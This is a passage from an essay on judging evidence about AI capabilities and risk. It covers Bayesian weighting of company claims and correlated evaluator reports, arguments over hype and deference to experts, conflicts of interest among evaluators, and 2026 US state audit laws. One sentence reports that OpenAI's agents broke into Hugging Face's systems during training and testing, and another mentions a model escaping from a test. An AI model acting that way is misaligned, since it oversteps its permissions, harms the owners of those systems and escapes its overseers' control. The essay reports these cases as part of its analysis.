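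(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 45%

Now suppose that an independent evaluator tests the model instead. The test detects a real ability 90% of the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time. A positive result would raise the original 30% to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

The company is slightly more likely than the test to report a real ability, but five times as likely to report one that isn't there. Its announcement multiplies the odds that the ability is real by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, while a positive test result multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A claim from an interested party is therefore weak evidence, but it should still raise the researcher's confidence somewhat.

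With these numbers, the researcher would learn more from silence than from an announcement, because the company would rarely keep quiet about a real ability. Silence would lower the estimate from 30% to about 4%. Researchers can no longer safely make that inference, because companies now withhold some of their strongest models and most dangerous findings.

Suppose a second evaluator with the same error rates also reports the ability. If its test is independent, the odds rise ninefold again and the estimate reaches 97%. But if both evaluators relied on the same private company logs, and the logs were misleading, they probably made the same mistake. The second report should then multiply the odds only by

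chance of the second report if the ability is real ÷ chance if it isn't

with both chances worked out *given the first report*. If these are 98% and 90%, the estimate rises from 79% to just 81%. The second report mostly shows that the first evaluator read the logs correctly.

In the November findings about Anthropic, Cotra's essay and the revised forecast by Lifland and colleagues both built on METR's redacted assessment. They add arguments about what the speed-up means, but they give a reader who already accepts METR's estimate no further evidence for it.

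The same caution applies to Mills's sources. If 24 independent people each raised the odds by a factor of 1.5, together they would raise the odds by a factor of about 17,000. But people who work at two companies, discuss the same incidents and have perhaps seen the same tests are far from independent.

### Crying wolf

Some critics think alignment researchers believe alarming claims too easily. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

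AI companies' incentives are a reason to doubt their capability claims. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described the two companies trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were acceptably safe. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. As with Mythos Preview, the warning also made the model look impressive. If a company would issue the same warning whatever its models could do, the warning is not evidence of their abilities.

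Jones's examples are less persuasive. They include Bill Gates's prediction that spam would end and Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars. These were sales promises, and neither man is one of the researchers now giving warnings. The forecasting record also counts against Ball, since company leaders were among the few who did not underestimate recent progress.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the claim that warnings about AI are a marketing plot, mainly by arguing that people who don't profit from the worry share it. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI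 or Anthropic existed. Alexander isn't neutral, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but these facts make the marketing claim hard to believe.

Amodei's long record of concern is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his warnings are correct. Someone who was worried in 2013 might be worried in 2026 whatever the new models could do, so his general concern is weak evidence about those models. A specific report of what a model did in a test is much more useful, especially if the result surprised the person reporting it.

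*How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a LessWrong post, defends some false alarms. If losing the flock would be a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, the shepherd should call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, even if that means up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf. A commenter replied that the neighbours may have less to lose. If a wolf is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they should ignore any alarm with less than a 10% chance of being right, and they will soon stop coming. AI warnings create a similar imbalance, because a researcher loses little by issuing one but a company loses a great deal by pausing development.

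The post proposes scoring people's warnings over time, which takes patience. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has given a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. If somebody gave accurate 10% warnings about 20 unrelated disasters, there would still be a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance that none of them happened. Hubinger has given one such warning, and the ten years have barely begun. Researchers can much sooner score warnings about smaller events, such as a model escaping from a test.

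### Waiting for proof

Others think the field waits too long for proof. A post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are informative. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, perhaps eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus formed. Researchers may not have that long to reach a consensus about AI. By the time they have designed a careful experiment, the technology may also have made it impossible to run. When METR tried to repeat its randomised study of programmers' speed with newer AI tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

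Arrhenius is a favorable example because people remember the speculations that came true. The same post also concedes that looser standards of evidence would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI laws. Its author hopes scientists can still reach a working consensus quickly, because there is so much to test in new models.

Much of this dispute disappears once people say what they want to use the evidence for. A 45% chance that a model can carry out a cyberattack is far too low for a paper to state that it can, but more than enough to justify testing the model or strengthening a network. The probability needed to justify a law that halts an industry is somewhere in between, and people who disagree about it may be disagreeing about how much harm a wrong decision would do.

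### Deferring to the pioneers

People who can't judge the evidence may defer to those who built the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* (2023) argues that they deserve more weight than most sources. They chose neural networks when symbolic AI dominated the field, persisted through a long period with few results, and turned out to be right.

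The same essay gives reasons not to defer too much to the pioneers of neural networks. They took up neural networks largely because brains inspired them, but backpropagation doesn't much resemble how brains learn. They also failed to predict the speed of recent progress. Marvin Minsky, who also won the Turing Award, wrongly guessed that deeper networks would be unproductive.

The three pioneers also disagree about the risk. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio now campaigns about the risk, while LeCun, who runs an AI company, isn't worried. Anyone who cites Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun has chosen between them for some reason other than their being pioneers.

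Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they view history and technological change differently, and that technical knowledge can't settle those differences. Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini's argument applies better to whether AI will transform society than to what next year's models will do. Technical experience should count for something on the narrower question, though people who train current models have more relevant experience than the field's pioneers.

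### Capability and its effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is improving quickly, but not that society will change as fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each has its own speed limits, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

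Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to study how to make trials faster, and criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

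Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could break this pattern. Kapoor and colleagues think most tests of it are too easy to grade, so they asked AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is necessary because results like this can go out of date within months.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it will, no jobs will be left for people. That is a good reply about jobs in the long run, but it doesn't show how soon hospitals or regulators would let AI take over.

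Accidents are a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during training and testing, before any customer had adopted the model. Slow adoption protects jobs and delays benefits, but it doesn't stop a capable model from doing harm while its developer is still training or testing it. An alignment researcher can accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy and still treat a new capability as urgent.

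### The field's own conflicts

Alignment researchers also have interests. Signs of danger attract money to their field, and several of the groups that supply its evidence share a funder. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and Redwood Research. Cotra worked on its AI safety grants before she joined METR. A funder tends to choose people whose approach it already finds convincing, so agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it looks, though the shared funding doesn't make their findings wrong.

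The evaluators and the companies also came from the same small group of people. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei said OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Christiano founded the nonprofit where METR began. Staff still move between the companies and the groups that judge them, so an evaluator may hesitate to offend a future employer.

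*Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a LessWrong post, suggests that this social overlap makes researchers lenient. They know the companies' employees and see them as competent and well-meaning, so they politely ask for improvements that those employees have no power to make. METR's public criticism of Anthropic shows that evaluators can be blunt about people they know, but outsiders can't see what an evaluator softens or leaves out to protect its access.

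### What makes an evaluator independent

Refusing a company's money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. It defines an independent evaluator as one that can use its own judgement and publish without undue influence, has the means to run and repeat its tests, and can keep operating over time.

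One paper examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Across the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires control over resources. The distinction is still useful. By this standard, METR was only partly independent at Anthropic, which controlled the data and could redact the reports.

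Kalkar and colleagues focus on who pays for evaluations and who sets the terms. Companies largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what becomes public, even when they invite evaluators to work inside their offices. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the companies' payments from the choice of evaluator, with intermediaries handling the money. They also propose that each finding apply only to a particular version of a system and a particular use, so customers could not treat a clean result for one model as an official finding about its successor. They work for organisations that would gain from rules requiring more evaluation, but their description of who controls access matches what happened to METR.

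### The new audit laws

Four US states passed laws about independent evaluation in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues use the term "independent verification organisation" for a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria.

| State | Passed | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia (HB 797) | April | Lets a state commission study whether verification organisations would be workable and useful |
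| Connecticut (HB 5222) | May | Starts a pilot in which the state can choose up to five of them to assess AI systems |
| Illinois (SB 315) | July | Requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits covering catastrophic risk, from 2028 |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | September | Creates an official designation for verification organisations; requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |

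Of these, only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to have an audit. California will certify organisations that show expertise and independence, but no developer has to hire one. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

A legal duty removes one of the evaluators' main weaknesses, because a company can't respond to a critical audit by ending audits. It may still be able to choose a friendlier auditor next time, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want to separate paying auditors from selecting them. A yearly audit is also slow for companies that release several frontier models a year.

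The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risk, so they won't settle whether a model has reached AGI or made a discovery in biology. They could help with claims about dangerous abilities, where outsiders most need access to private evidence. But very few people outside the companies have examined this evidence, and many of them came from the companies or hope to be invited back.
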